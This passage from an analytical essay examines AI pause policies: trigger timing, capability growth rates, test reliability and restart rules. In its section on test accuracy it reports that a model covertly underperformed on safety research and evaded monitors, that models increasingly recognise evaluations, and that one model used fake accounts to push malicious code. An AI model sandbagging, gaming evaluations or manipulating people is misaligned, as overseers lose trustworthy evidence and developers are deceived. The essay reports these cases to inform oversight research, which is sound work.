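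| Productivity of research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to pause | Fall in risk, pausing at month 0 | Fall in risk, pausing at the best month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

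Only the combination of better research and fading knowledge favours a much later pause, and even then the gain over pausing at once is about 3 points. Bostrom favours late pauses more strongly, partly because AI in his model causes a catastrophe only at launch. Gan's developer runs a risk throughout the climb, so by the time of a late pause it has already faced some of that risk without the protection of a pause. A developer whose models are already in heavy internal use is closer to Gan's case.

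The ceiling restricts the choice further, because the hazard must stay below it before the pause, during it and throughout the climb that follows. The pause also can't exceed the 12 months available. With tripled productivity and half of the knowledge fading, no 12-month pause satisfies a ceiling of 0.0492, because an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months. At a looser ceiling of 0.15, a pause works only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. Too much of the knowledge from an earlier pause fades, and by the time a later one starts, the hazard has already exceeded the ceiling.

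### Which of Gan's conclusions survive other inputs

These figures depend on judgements by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. Those judgements include the 18-month climb, the 75 per cent risk and the year of delay. The productivity of safety research is derived from another judgement, that a strict system of outside safety assessment would reduce the risk to about 40 per cent. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive research must be to give the same result. On this calculation, a month of research at the usual share removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. The limits of 0.57 and 0.69 are fractions of that estimated productivity, so they depend on the same judgement.

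The two fractions do not depend on how risky the climb is, provided the ceiling changes in proportion to the risk. Other forecasters are less pessimistic than the AI Futures Project, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent for comparable catastrophes. Gan reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 per cent, lowering the ceiling in proportion, to as little as 0.0018 a month. The fractions stayed at 0.57 and 0.69 each time.

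The results change more if the climb to full speed takes 36 months. The limits fall to 0.50 and 0.59, but customers lose 43 per cent of five years' services under learn-then-replay, instead of 13 per cent. Pausing at the start is still best if knowledge lasts. If half of it fades and productivity does not rise, the best time to pause moves from month 2.1 to month 21.3.

The least secure result is that learn-then-replay works at all. If half of early safety knowledge no longer applies by the end of the climb, the policy needs 1.07 times the fitted productivity, up from 0.69 times.

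A minimum stock of safety knowledge is needed whatever the numbers, because the requirement follows from the hazard equation. If safety research could turn out to be almost useless, nobody can guarantee a tight ceiling on the danger by a fixed date. To guarantee one, a regulator needs evidence that a month of research reduces the danger by at least some known amount, and that the reduction carries over to stronger models.

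## Whether triggers fire early enough

A staged rule also needs a trigger that fires while the developer still has time to respond. A model can pass the trigger the day after a test and go unnoticed until the next one. The developer then has to work out what the results mean and put stronger safeguards in place. All of this has to fit between the trigger and the danger:

lead time ≥ time between tests + time to analyse the results + time to install safeguards.

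If the three delays add up to ten months and the danger comes eight months after the model passes the trigger, the developer is two months late even though every test worked. The developer can also miss the warning if the tests are too far apart, as the missed-warning formula showed.

### How far capability moves during the delays

Most triggers in company policies are levels of ability, not dates, so a developer has to know how fast ability grows. METR measures this with the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, now doubles about every 3.6 months.

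If capability doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(d/T) during a delay of d months. The trigger must be set below the dangerous level by at least that factor, which is the safety buffer. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, capability grows by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, in six months. If, for illustration, a developer tests every six months, takes one month to analyse the results and needs three more to install safeguards, capability grows about sevenfold over those ten months.

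The required buffer used to be much smaller. From 2019 through 2025, the horizon doubled roughly every seven months, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Total delay | Growth with a seven-month doubling time | Growth with a 3.6-month doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 10 months | 2.7-fold | 6.9-fold |
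| 15 months | 4.4-fold | 18-fold |

Suppose that a model became dangerous once it could do tasks that take a person 100 hours. At the older pace of progress, a trigger set at 37 hours would have fired ten months before that point. At the current pace, the trigger has to be set at about 15 hours to fire that early, and the best public models can already do tasks of up to 27 hours.

A developer that stops training as soon as it learns that the trigger has fired needs a smaller buffer, because its own models largely stop improving while it installs the safeguards. The buffer then has to cover only the first seven months, and it falls from sevenfold to about fourfold. A developer can get the same reduction without a pause by building the safeguards before the trigger fires.

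These figures apply to software tasks, and an ability such as advising on weapons may grow at a different rate. Growth also comes in jumps. METR's estimate of the horizon rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. Steady doubling every 3.6 months would have raised it to only about 8 hours in that time.

The doubling time is better established than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. An error of that size would put growth over ten months between 5.8-fold and 8.5-fold. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to more than four months of progress.

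The problem gets worse when a model can do nearly all the tasks in a test. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the ends of that interval are 13 months apart. A developer that needed ten months could not have told from this result whether it had that much time left.

### Test intervals and buffers

Anthropic tried to build lead time into its first policy, in 2023, although nobody had yet built the most dangerous models it covered. The company would test after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements made after training. It kept a sixfold buffer, so the tests were meant to give a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger was expected.

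The buffer was a sixfold rise in effective compute, not much larger than the fourfold step between tests. A model that narrowly missed the trigger at one test could have four times the effective compute by the next, which would put it at two thirds of the dangerous level. The remaining time depends on how fast effective compute grows. If raw compute grows fivefold a year and methods become ten times as efficient each year, effective compute grows fiftyfold a year, and a sixfold rise takes about five and a half months. Testing every three months would leave two and a half months to analyse the results and respond. Testing only at every fourfold rise would leave about five weeks.

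In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the three-month interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the reasons. Testing every three months had forced staff to prioritize frequent tests over more thorough ones and over work on better methods. The science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine confidently how large the buffer should be. Anthropic also found that new research could make a specific testing method outdated.

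Both reasons are plausible. A thorough test every six months can be better than a superficial one every three, particularly if the superficial one misses the ability. But the longer interval adds three months to the delay, and at METR's current rate the horizon grows 1.8-fold in that time. Not knowing how large a buffer should be is also a poor reason to have no fixed one, because a buffer is meant to cover uncertainty about how far away the danger is.

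Anthropic replaced the buffer with a requirement for an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold, along with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change the results. This put the burden of proof on those who wanted to continue. It also made the rule harder to check, because outsiders have to trust the company's judgement of what is far enough, whereas they could see whether it had kept a sixfold margin.

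A company can also lose lead time by moving a trigger closer to the danger. Anthropic's trigger for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the people making them. Since May 2026 it has covered only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about. That may well be true, but the narrower trigger will fire later. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's August risk report concluded that its models may significantly help people making these weapons but do not meet the new threshold.

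### Whether the tests show what a model can do

The calculation so far assumes that the tests are accurate. If testers bring out only half of a model's ability, the trigger fires one doubling late, which is 3.6 months at the current rate. If they bring out only a quarter, it fires more than seven months late, and the delay uses up most of a ten-month lead.

Anthropic's first policy set aside 1 per cent of compute for elicitation. The 2024 version instead required testers to match the effort potential attackers would probably make. This is the right comparison in principle, but testers have to guess how much effort and skill an attacker will bring.

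In the talk *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director Chris Painter (2025) describes a further difficulty: a company that wants to show a model is safe because it lacks an ability has to establish an upper limit on what the model can do. This means giving the model harder and harder tasks until it starts to fail. If the model passes them all, the test has established only a lower limit on its ability.

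METR had spent months designing AI research tasks that would take an expert eight hours. In early 2025, models were already doing about as well on them as people did in their first two hours. Painter expected even these tasks to become too easy soon, and suggested that companies might need triggers based on how people use AI or on reports of incidents. The August risk report supports this concern, since Anthropic's clearest tests had by then hit their ceiling and could no longer measure improvements.

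A model may also do less than it can. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16 per cent when it was presented as research on making models more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, which grew during reinforcement learning and was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work.

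OpenAI did not find the exact cause, and it thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks. The experiment shows that a model's score can fall by more than a third because of how testers describe a task, and that the developer may not notice. It tested research work, so it doesn't show that Astra hides dangerous abilities. The result also affects the last term of the timing condition, because a developer that relies on AI to help build safeguards will need longer to finish them if the AI works less well on safety than on other research.

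Testers can look for this kind of underperformance. When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was unlikely to be holding back on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident in the results, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR warned that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

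Models have since become much more alert to tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. This suspicion does not necessarily change the model's behaviour, but testers have very few runs without it for comparison.

Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor studied 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests and found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, according to a November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*. This is a more direct problem for triggers based on risk, which rely on evidence that a model behaves well, than for triggers based on capability. A capability score is misleading only if the model also has some reason to score low.

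Once a model recognises tests, even an improvement in its behaviour is hard to interpret. In one UK AI Security Institute test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the Institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the change. Better training would have reduced the danger, while greater awareness would have left Anthropic without a warning of it.

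METR faced the same uncertainty when it reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed little danger from misalignment as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because safeguards or alignment training would prevent the harm. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

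Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that the company left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) itself lists several similar limitations, including that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes and that these capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

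An argument that a model is safe because it lacks an ability has to be renewed often. The review appeared on 20 October, about three months after the date the assessment covered, and at METR's rate the time horizon grows about 1.8-fold in that time. Even if the reviewers were right about the July models, their conclusion may have been weak evidence about the models Anthropic was using by October.

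### The threshold for automated AI research

The trigger for AI that speeds up AI research is the hardest to time. Anthropic added a threshold for this in October 2024 because such a model could lead to advances faster than anyone could evaluate them. In March 2025 the company split the threshold in two, with one level for AI that can do all the work of a junior researcher and another for AI that can dramatically speed up progress. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, then revised the definition again in April and July.

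Under the July version, a model would meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. "Dramatic acceleration" would also meet it. This requires that Anthropic observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI, that automation plausibly account for much of the increase, and that the trend seem likely to lead to even more acceleration.

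Twice the rate means two years' progress in one. If effective compute would normally rise ninefold in a year, it would have to rise 81-fold to meet the threshold. Making researchers twice as productive may not be enough, because progress also depends on computing power and on how long experiments take. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa used the amount of code Anthropic's staff were producing to estimate that coding agents had more than doubled individual researchers' output. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that the company met the threshold.

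In the July revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI made research much faster than it would otherwise be, but other sources of progress slowed down enough to keep the overall pace the same. Its reason was that this pace might continue unchanged. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing rate, and it admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

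Excluding the case where a slowdown elsewhere offsets AI's contribution makes sense for detecting a runaway process, but it delays the warning. AI's contribution is already large in that case, and only the slowdown keeps the overall pace steady. If the slowdown ended, progress could speed up with no further advance in what the models can do.

A rate of progress is also slow to measure, because several models have to appear before a change in the trend stands out from the noise. Anthropic at first relied partly on a staff survey. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the company's February risk report on automated research and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before it could automate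 all of it. METR accepted that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that emerged after the model in question was released.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen staff and examined internal data on test scores, training compute and AI use. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

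These figures are very close to the threshold, and the uncertainty covers both sides of it:

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier trend |
| --- | --- |
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times |
| 95 per cent confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

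Such data alone cannot show whether a trigger set at exactly 2 has been reached, so somebody has to judge. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2, but METR also saw a private version that was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2 and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version also said it was plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

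METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, and says it is plausible that those models had already crossed what METR calls the early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, almost four months after the date it covered, and the horizon doubles in about that time. The earlier calculation allowed one month for analysis, which looks optimistic when outside reviewers have to confirm the result.

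Anthropic changed its position within the same few days. On 2 November it warned in its amended prospectus that it might imminently meet the threshold, and that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only after it had happened, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026). On 9 November the company published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, concluding with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. A day later it announced in a second amendment that the company had met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the assessment and the announcement can both be true, because Anthropic based the announcement on the models it expected to build and on its overall rate of progress.

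A trigger that can fire on a forecast gives a company more lead time than one that requires a finished model. It is less clear whether Anthropic's trigger fired early. Anthropic acted ahead of the danger, as the rule intends, if the July models had not crossed the threshold, but it was nearly four months late if they had. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded from the November assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

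Forecasts in this field have also tended to be too low. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Cotra forecast in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought this was much too conservative. Outsiders have even less evidence, because the acceleration becomes clear only when the company's unreleased models are included. The public models alone are consistent with a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend.

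The threshold matters so much because it affects the timing of all the others. If the horizon came to double every 1.8 months instead of every 3.6, capability would grow about 47-fold in ten months instead of sevenfold. A buffer large enough for biological weapons or cyberattacks at the slower rate would then be far too small. Painter also supports testing for automated research because a company whose models can improve themselves can no longer make confident claims about what those models cannot do. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

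### When a test overstates the danger

Triggers can also fire too early, because a model may do well on a test without being of much use in practice. METR found in March 2026 that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the recent AI agents' solutions that passed the automatic checks in a widely used coding test.

AI models do well on written biology questions, but Karnofsky warned that a model that does well on them could still be useless to a novice. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. The help made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

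This is better evidence about practical help than any set of questions, and it suggests that a trigger based on questions alone would have fired too soon for those models. But it does not rule out a moderate effect. If a tenth of unaided novices could complete the tasks and a model doubled that share, a trial of 153 people split evenly into two groups would find a significant difference only about 40% of the time.

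The trial's results appeared more than half a year after the models it tested, and by then developers had released stronger ones. If a developer waited seven months for such a trial before acting on a worrying score, its total delay would rise from ten months to seventeen. At METR's rate for software, capability would grow about 26-fold in those seventeen months. A developer therefore usually has to respond to the quick test, even though it may be a false alarm, and use the trial afterwards to decide whether to keep the safeguards.

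## Where to set the trigger and the restart point

A developer that acts on quick tests will sometimes pause over a model that was safe. It could avoid most of these false alarms by setting the trigger higher, but it would then miss more of the dangerous models. Suppose a test has twelve tasks that a dangerous model could do. If the developer stops when a model completes three of them, it will stop often and have only a weak model to study during the pause. If it waits until a model completes ten, researchers can experiment on a model much like the one they fear, but by then staff may be using that model and a thief could copy it.

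### The cut-off

Signal detection theory, which engineers developed to help radar operators tell aircraft from noise, gives a rule for balancing the two errors. Let p be the chance, before the test, that a model is dangerous. The likelihood ratio, L, is the probability of the test result if the model is dangerous, divided by its probability if the model is safe. By Bayes' rule, the odds of danger after the test are L × p/(1 − p). If going ahead with a dangerous model costs M and stopping for a safe one costs N, the developer should stop when

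L × p/(1 − p) × M > N, or L > (1 − p)/p × N/M.

In the earlier example, the chance of danger is 10 per cent, a catastrophe is a loss of 60, and stopping permanently gives up a benefit of 10. The cut-off is 9 × 10/60 = 1.5, so the developer should stop if the result is more than 1.5 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one.

To turn this into a test score, suppose that safe models score 40 on average and dangerous ones 60, with a bell-shaped spread and a standard deviation of 10 in both groups:

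| Case | Cut-off for L | Stop at a score of | Dangerous models caught | Safe models stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 1.5 | 52 | 79% | 11% |
| The chance of danger is 30% | 0.39 | 45 | 93% | 30% |
| The loss is 600 | 0.15 | 41 | 97% | 48% |
| The company bears only 5 of the loss | 18 | 64 | 33% | 0.7% |

When the loss is 600, a good trigger stops almost half of all safe models, so a trigger can have a high rate of false alarms and still be well set. The company in the last row has the same test and beliefs as society, but the trigger that suits it would miss two thirds of the dangerous models.

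Nobody can draw these curves for real AI systems, because developers have no set of models known to be dangerous that they could test. The formula is more useful for finding out why two people want different triggers. They may disagree about how likely danger is, how bad it would be, or how much harm a needless stop would do.

### When a test is worth waiting for

In the two-period example, a period of research revealed for certain whether the model was dangerous. Suppose it instead produces a test that catches half of dangerous models and wrongly stops 10 per cent of safe ones. The developer waits, runs the test, and goes ahead if the model passes. Waiting is then worth

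0.9 × (0.9 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 60) = 4.59,

which is well below the 8.1 from a perfect test but still better than the 3 from going ahead now. If the test catches only a fifth of dangerous models, waiting is worth 2.97, and the developer should go ahead at once. The break-even point is a test that catches about 21 per cent.

The weaker test is twice as likely to raise an alarm for a dangerous model as for a safe one. This ratio of 2 is above the cut-off of 1.5, so a developer that already had the result should stop, even though the test was not worth a period's delay. Models that recognise tests can make a useful test fall below the break-even point. A test that would otherwise catch 40 per cent of dangerous models catches only 20 per cent if half of them recognise it and behave well.

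The cut-off also shows how many false alarms are worth accepting. If the developer makes the better test more sensitive, so that it catches 80 per cent of dangerous models but stops 30 per cent of safe ones, waiting is still worth exactly 4.59. The change adds 30 percentage points of detection and 20 of false alarms, a ratio of 1.5. A higher ratio would make the change worthwhile.

### A late trigger

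People who favour a late trigger think that extra time is more useful shortly before models become dangerous. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* calls the range of ability just below the dangerous level the "critical window". Models in this window most closely resemble the dangerous ones and can do some of the safety research themselves. A six-month pause that ends before the window opens delays everything by six months but adds no time inside the window.

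The pause could even shorten the window, because it builds an overhang, a stock of improved chips and methods that developers can use all at once when the pause ends. If effective compute kept growing fiftyfold a year during a six-month pause, a developer that had been scaling in small steps could then take a sevenfold step.

According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, this rebound happens only if the limit ends suddenly and progress can return to roughly where it would have been. A regulator can prevent a sudden end by raising the limit gradually. Progress is less likely to catch up if the pause also slows research, since developers learn a lot about methods from large training runs.

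The case for a late trigger also assumes that stronger models will help safety research enough to justify the added danger. OpenAI found that Astra did worse on work presented as safety research, which is a reason to doubt this. Gan's condition for a late pause, which counts the protection lost in the meantime, is hard to meet unless early safety knowledge goes out of date. The developer must also notice the window when it arrives, but *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* accepts that people may be in one without knowing it.

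Some of the preparation can start before any trigger fires. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that moves computing power from customers to safety research early on. In the main scenario, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent without delaying any capability. Taking computing power from capability research as well gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but the developer also spends longer at each level of danger.

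### An early trigger

A 2026 proposal for an international pause sets the limit by time instead of ability, using the idea of breakout time from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having a bomb. For AI, breakout time is how long a skilled, well-funded group that broke the rules would need to get from the strongest permitted model to a gravely dangerous one. The proposed breakout time is two to three years, in the hope that even if the estimate is badly wrong, the true figure would be at least one year, enough for slow institutions to react.

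Breakout time shrinks as the limit rises, perhaps quickly, because AI models help to build their successors. Suppose that going from 60 to 80 per cent of the dangerous level takes nine months, and going from 80 to 100 per cent takes six. Raising the limit from 60 to 80 per cent would then cut breakout time from fifteen months to six.

Restricting chips also lengthens breakout time. If capability doubled every 3.6 months, as on METR's software tasks, a two-year breakout time would need a buffer of about 100-fold. If chip restrictions cut the rule-breakers' pace to a quarter of that, a buffer of about threefold would be enough. The permitted level would have to fall again if someone published a more efficient training method.

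This approach has the advantage of stating the trigger as lead time, which is what the people responding to it need. But by the proposal's own estimate, fully automated AI research is only one or two years away, so a breakout time of two to three years would mean deleting some existing models, including GPT-6. A ban also could not push rule-breakers back further than the best models whose weights are already public, which by the proposal's estimate are six to eight months behind the leaders.

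In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Dickens (2026) argues for an early pause on political grounds. He calls an AI human-level if it can do most jobs at least as well as skilled people. Such an AI would be so valuable that companies would lobby hard against a pause. It could also speed up capability research, probably more than safety research, because capability improvements are easier to measure. One person in a garage might then be able to do research that once took a team of specialists, and a government would struggle to detect it. Dickens also doubts that a plan made today would still work after AI had transformed the economy.

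Some evidence supports the point about money. Anthropic has just gone public and has adopted a much shorter waiting period than its chief executive recommends for the industry. But it has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, so commercial pressure does not rule out every pause. Astra does weaker work on safety research, which fits the claim that AI will help capability research more, though it is unclear whether this is for the reason Dickens gives.

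Dickens himself offers the counterargument that if AI takes people's jobs, the public may turn against it strongly enough to outweigh the economic pressure, making a later pause easier. That may well happen, but it would help only if the job losses came before the danger. An AI system could help someone build a weapon, or take over much of AI research inside a company, without first causing mass unemployment.

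Delays in current testing are another reason to set the trigger early, because a late trigger works only if the developer can detect the approaching danger and respond in time.

### Risk limits in numbers

Some proposals limit the risk itself. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a government could require each company to keep the risk of existential catastrophe it creates below 1 per cent per month. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk in advance, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates.

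The figure comes from the scenario that Gan also used, in which outside assessment lowers the risk of the 18-month climb from 75 to around 40 per cent while the United States stays ahead of China. A 40 per cent risk is a cumulative hazard of 0.51, or about 0.9 per cent per company per month when spread over 18 months and three companies. The limit therefore reflects what the group thinks the United States could achieve alone, and the group calls it "enormously high".

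For comparison, the FAA allows a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a catastrophic failure condition in an aircraft. A risk of one per cent a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the outcome would be much worse.

Nobody could confirm from experience that a company was below the limit, because it would take about 300 months (25 years) without a catastrophe to be 95 per cent confident that the monthly risk was under 1 per cent. Assessors would have to rely on judgement, and the result could depend on how a government combined their estimates. If three assessors put the risk at 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent, the average is 3.7 per cent and the company must stop, but the median is 1 per cent, exactly at the limit.

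A numerical limit on risk rewards a company for making its work safer. A developer could continue by choosing a safer but less efficient training method, which would not help it under a limit on compute. People would still have to agree on what the risk limit is meant to achieve. For example, the acceptable launch risk under Bostrom's standard was about twenty times as high as under one based on humanity's survival.

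### How a pause ends

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a fixed wait, which ends on a set date, as part of a wider law. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could extend it substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and may lengthen it over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

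annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how an auditor could check a somewhat broader rule. The developer sends the auditor a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. For a set number of days, it may use that version only for safety testing. It can keep training the model, because a ban on training would let better methods pile up and would give the developer a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, such as an attack by another AI model, the auditor could release one named version early.

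Two groups have estimated how much such waits would slow AI down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, both used models from the AI Futures Project, so their results are not independent:

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
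| AI research fully automated (Lifland) | 2 weeks | About 2 months, for 60 to 90 days |
| Nearly all white-collar work automated (Lifland) | 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for 60 days |

Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, estimates more crudely that holding back each of six generations of models for 14 days would add 84 days of delay. He considers this hopelessly inadequate. Lifland calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and sees some value in practising the technique, but wants a longer wait.

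A date is easy to verify, but it arrives whether or not anyone has learned enough. METR's review of Anthropic's July models appeared almost four months after the date it covered, so even a 90-day wait would have ended before it came out. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a reactor. But a reactor's safety rods respond automatically to danger, while the wait lasts just as long for a reassuring model as for an alarming one unless the agency steps in.

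A paused company could be required to stay paused until it convinces outside auditors, with an evidence-based argument often called a safety case, that its model will not cause harm or escape control. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgements while companies pressed them to approve, and Westover expects them to let dangerous models through. They could also keep a safe model paused for too long.

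Signal detection gives a minimum standard for such a case. In the example, an alarm from the test that catches half of dangerous models raises the chance of danger from 10 to 36 per cent. A pass is only 1.8 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one, so two passes after the alarm lower the chance of danger only to 14.6 per cent. That is still above the 14.3 per cent at which going ahead breaks even, so the developer needs three passes to resume. A company that reruns a failed test and resumes after one pass restarts much too soon. Three passes are enough only if the test's errors are independent, so auditors should ask for a different kind of evidence instead of more runs of the same test.

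Restarting at a research milestone, as in Pachocki's common limits, makes the pause last as long as the research takes. Suppose a method for monitoring a new model takes a year to develop on average, with the same chance of success in every month. A 90-day pause would have a 78 per cent chance of ending before the method was ready. A pause tied to the milestone would last until the method was ready, but would have a 5 per cent chance of lasting more than three years. The developer would also have to choose the right milestone in advance, and might reach it without having made the next model safe.

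Anthropic's delay in pretraining combines a minimum wait with a judgement about progress. The company moved the start from November to January and said it would wait longer if its safety and security work was not satisfactory by then. It used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. But Anthropic has published no standard for what counts as satisfactory, and it makes the decision itself. Lifland estimates the delay will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low.

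A pause can also end for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) supports a pause by one company that ends if rivals do not join. This condition limits how much of its lead the company can lose, but its model may be no safer when training resumes.

### Separate points for stopping and resuming

If a developer stopped and restarted work at the same level of risk, such as 14 per cent, an estimate that moved between 13 and 15 per cent would repeatedly interrupt it. Economists have studied the same problem for factories and mines. In *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989), Avinash Dixit considered a firm that pays a fixed amount to start production and faces a price that fluctuates at random. In the main numerical example, starting production costs 4 and running it costs 1 per unit. If the firm ignored uncertainty, it would start when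 the price was above 1.10 and shut when it was below 1.00. Taking uncertainty into account, it should start only above 1.47 and shut only below 0.77.

Between those two prices, the firm should carry on with whatever it is already doing. Economists call this hysteresis, which means an effect outlasts its cause. If the firm starts producing when the price rises to 1.50, it keeps producing when the price falls back to 1.20, even though it would not have started at 1.20.

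The trigger and the restart point also differ in the AI example when switching is costly. Going ahead is worth 10 − 70p, where p is the risk. If stopping costs 3 because staff and chips stand idle, a developer that is going ahead should stop only when this value is below −3, which means a risk above 18.6 per cent. If restarting costs another 3, a paused developer should resume only when the value is above 3, which means a risk below 10 per cent.

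Uncertainty widens Dixit's gap in both directions, but a developer should respond to it only by demanding more safety before restarting, not by tolerating more danger before stopping. Dixit's firm can wait before shutting because it loses only a little each month and the price may recover. A developer that waits before stopping may suffer a catastrophe in the meantime, whereas it can undo an unnecessary pause with some loss.

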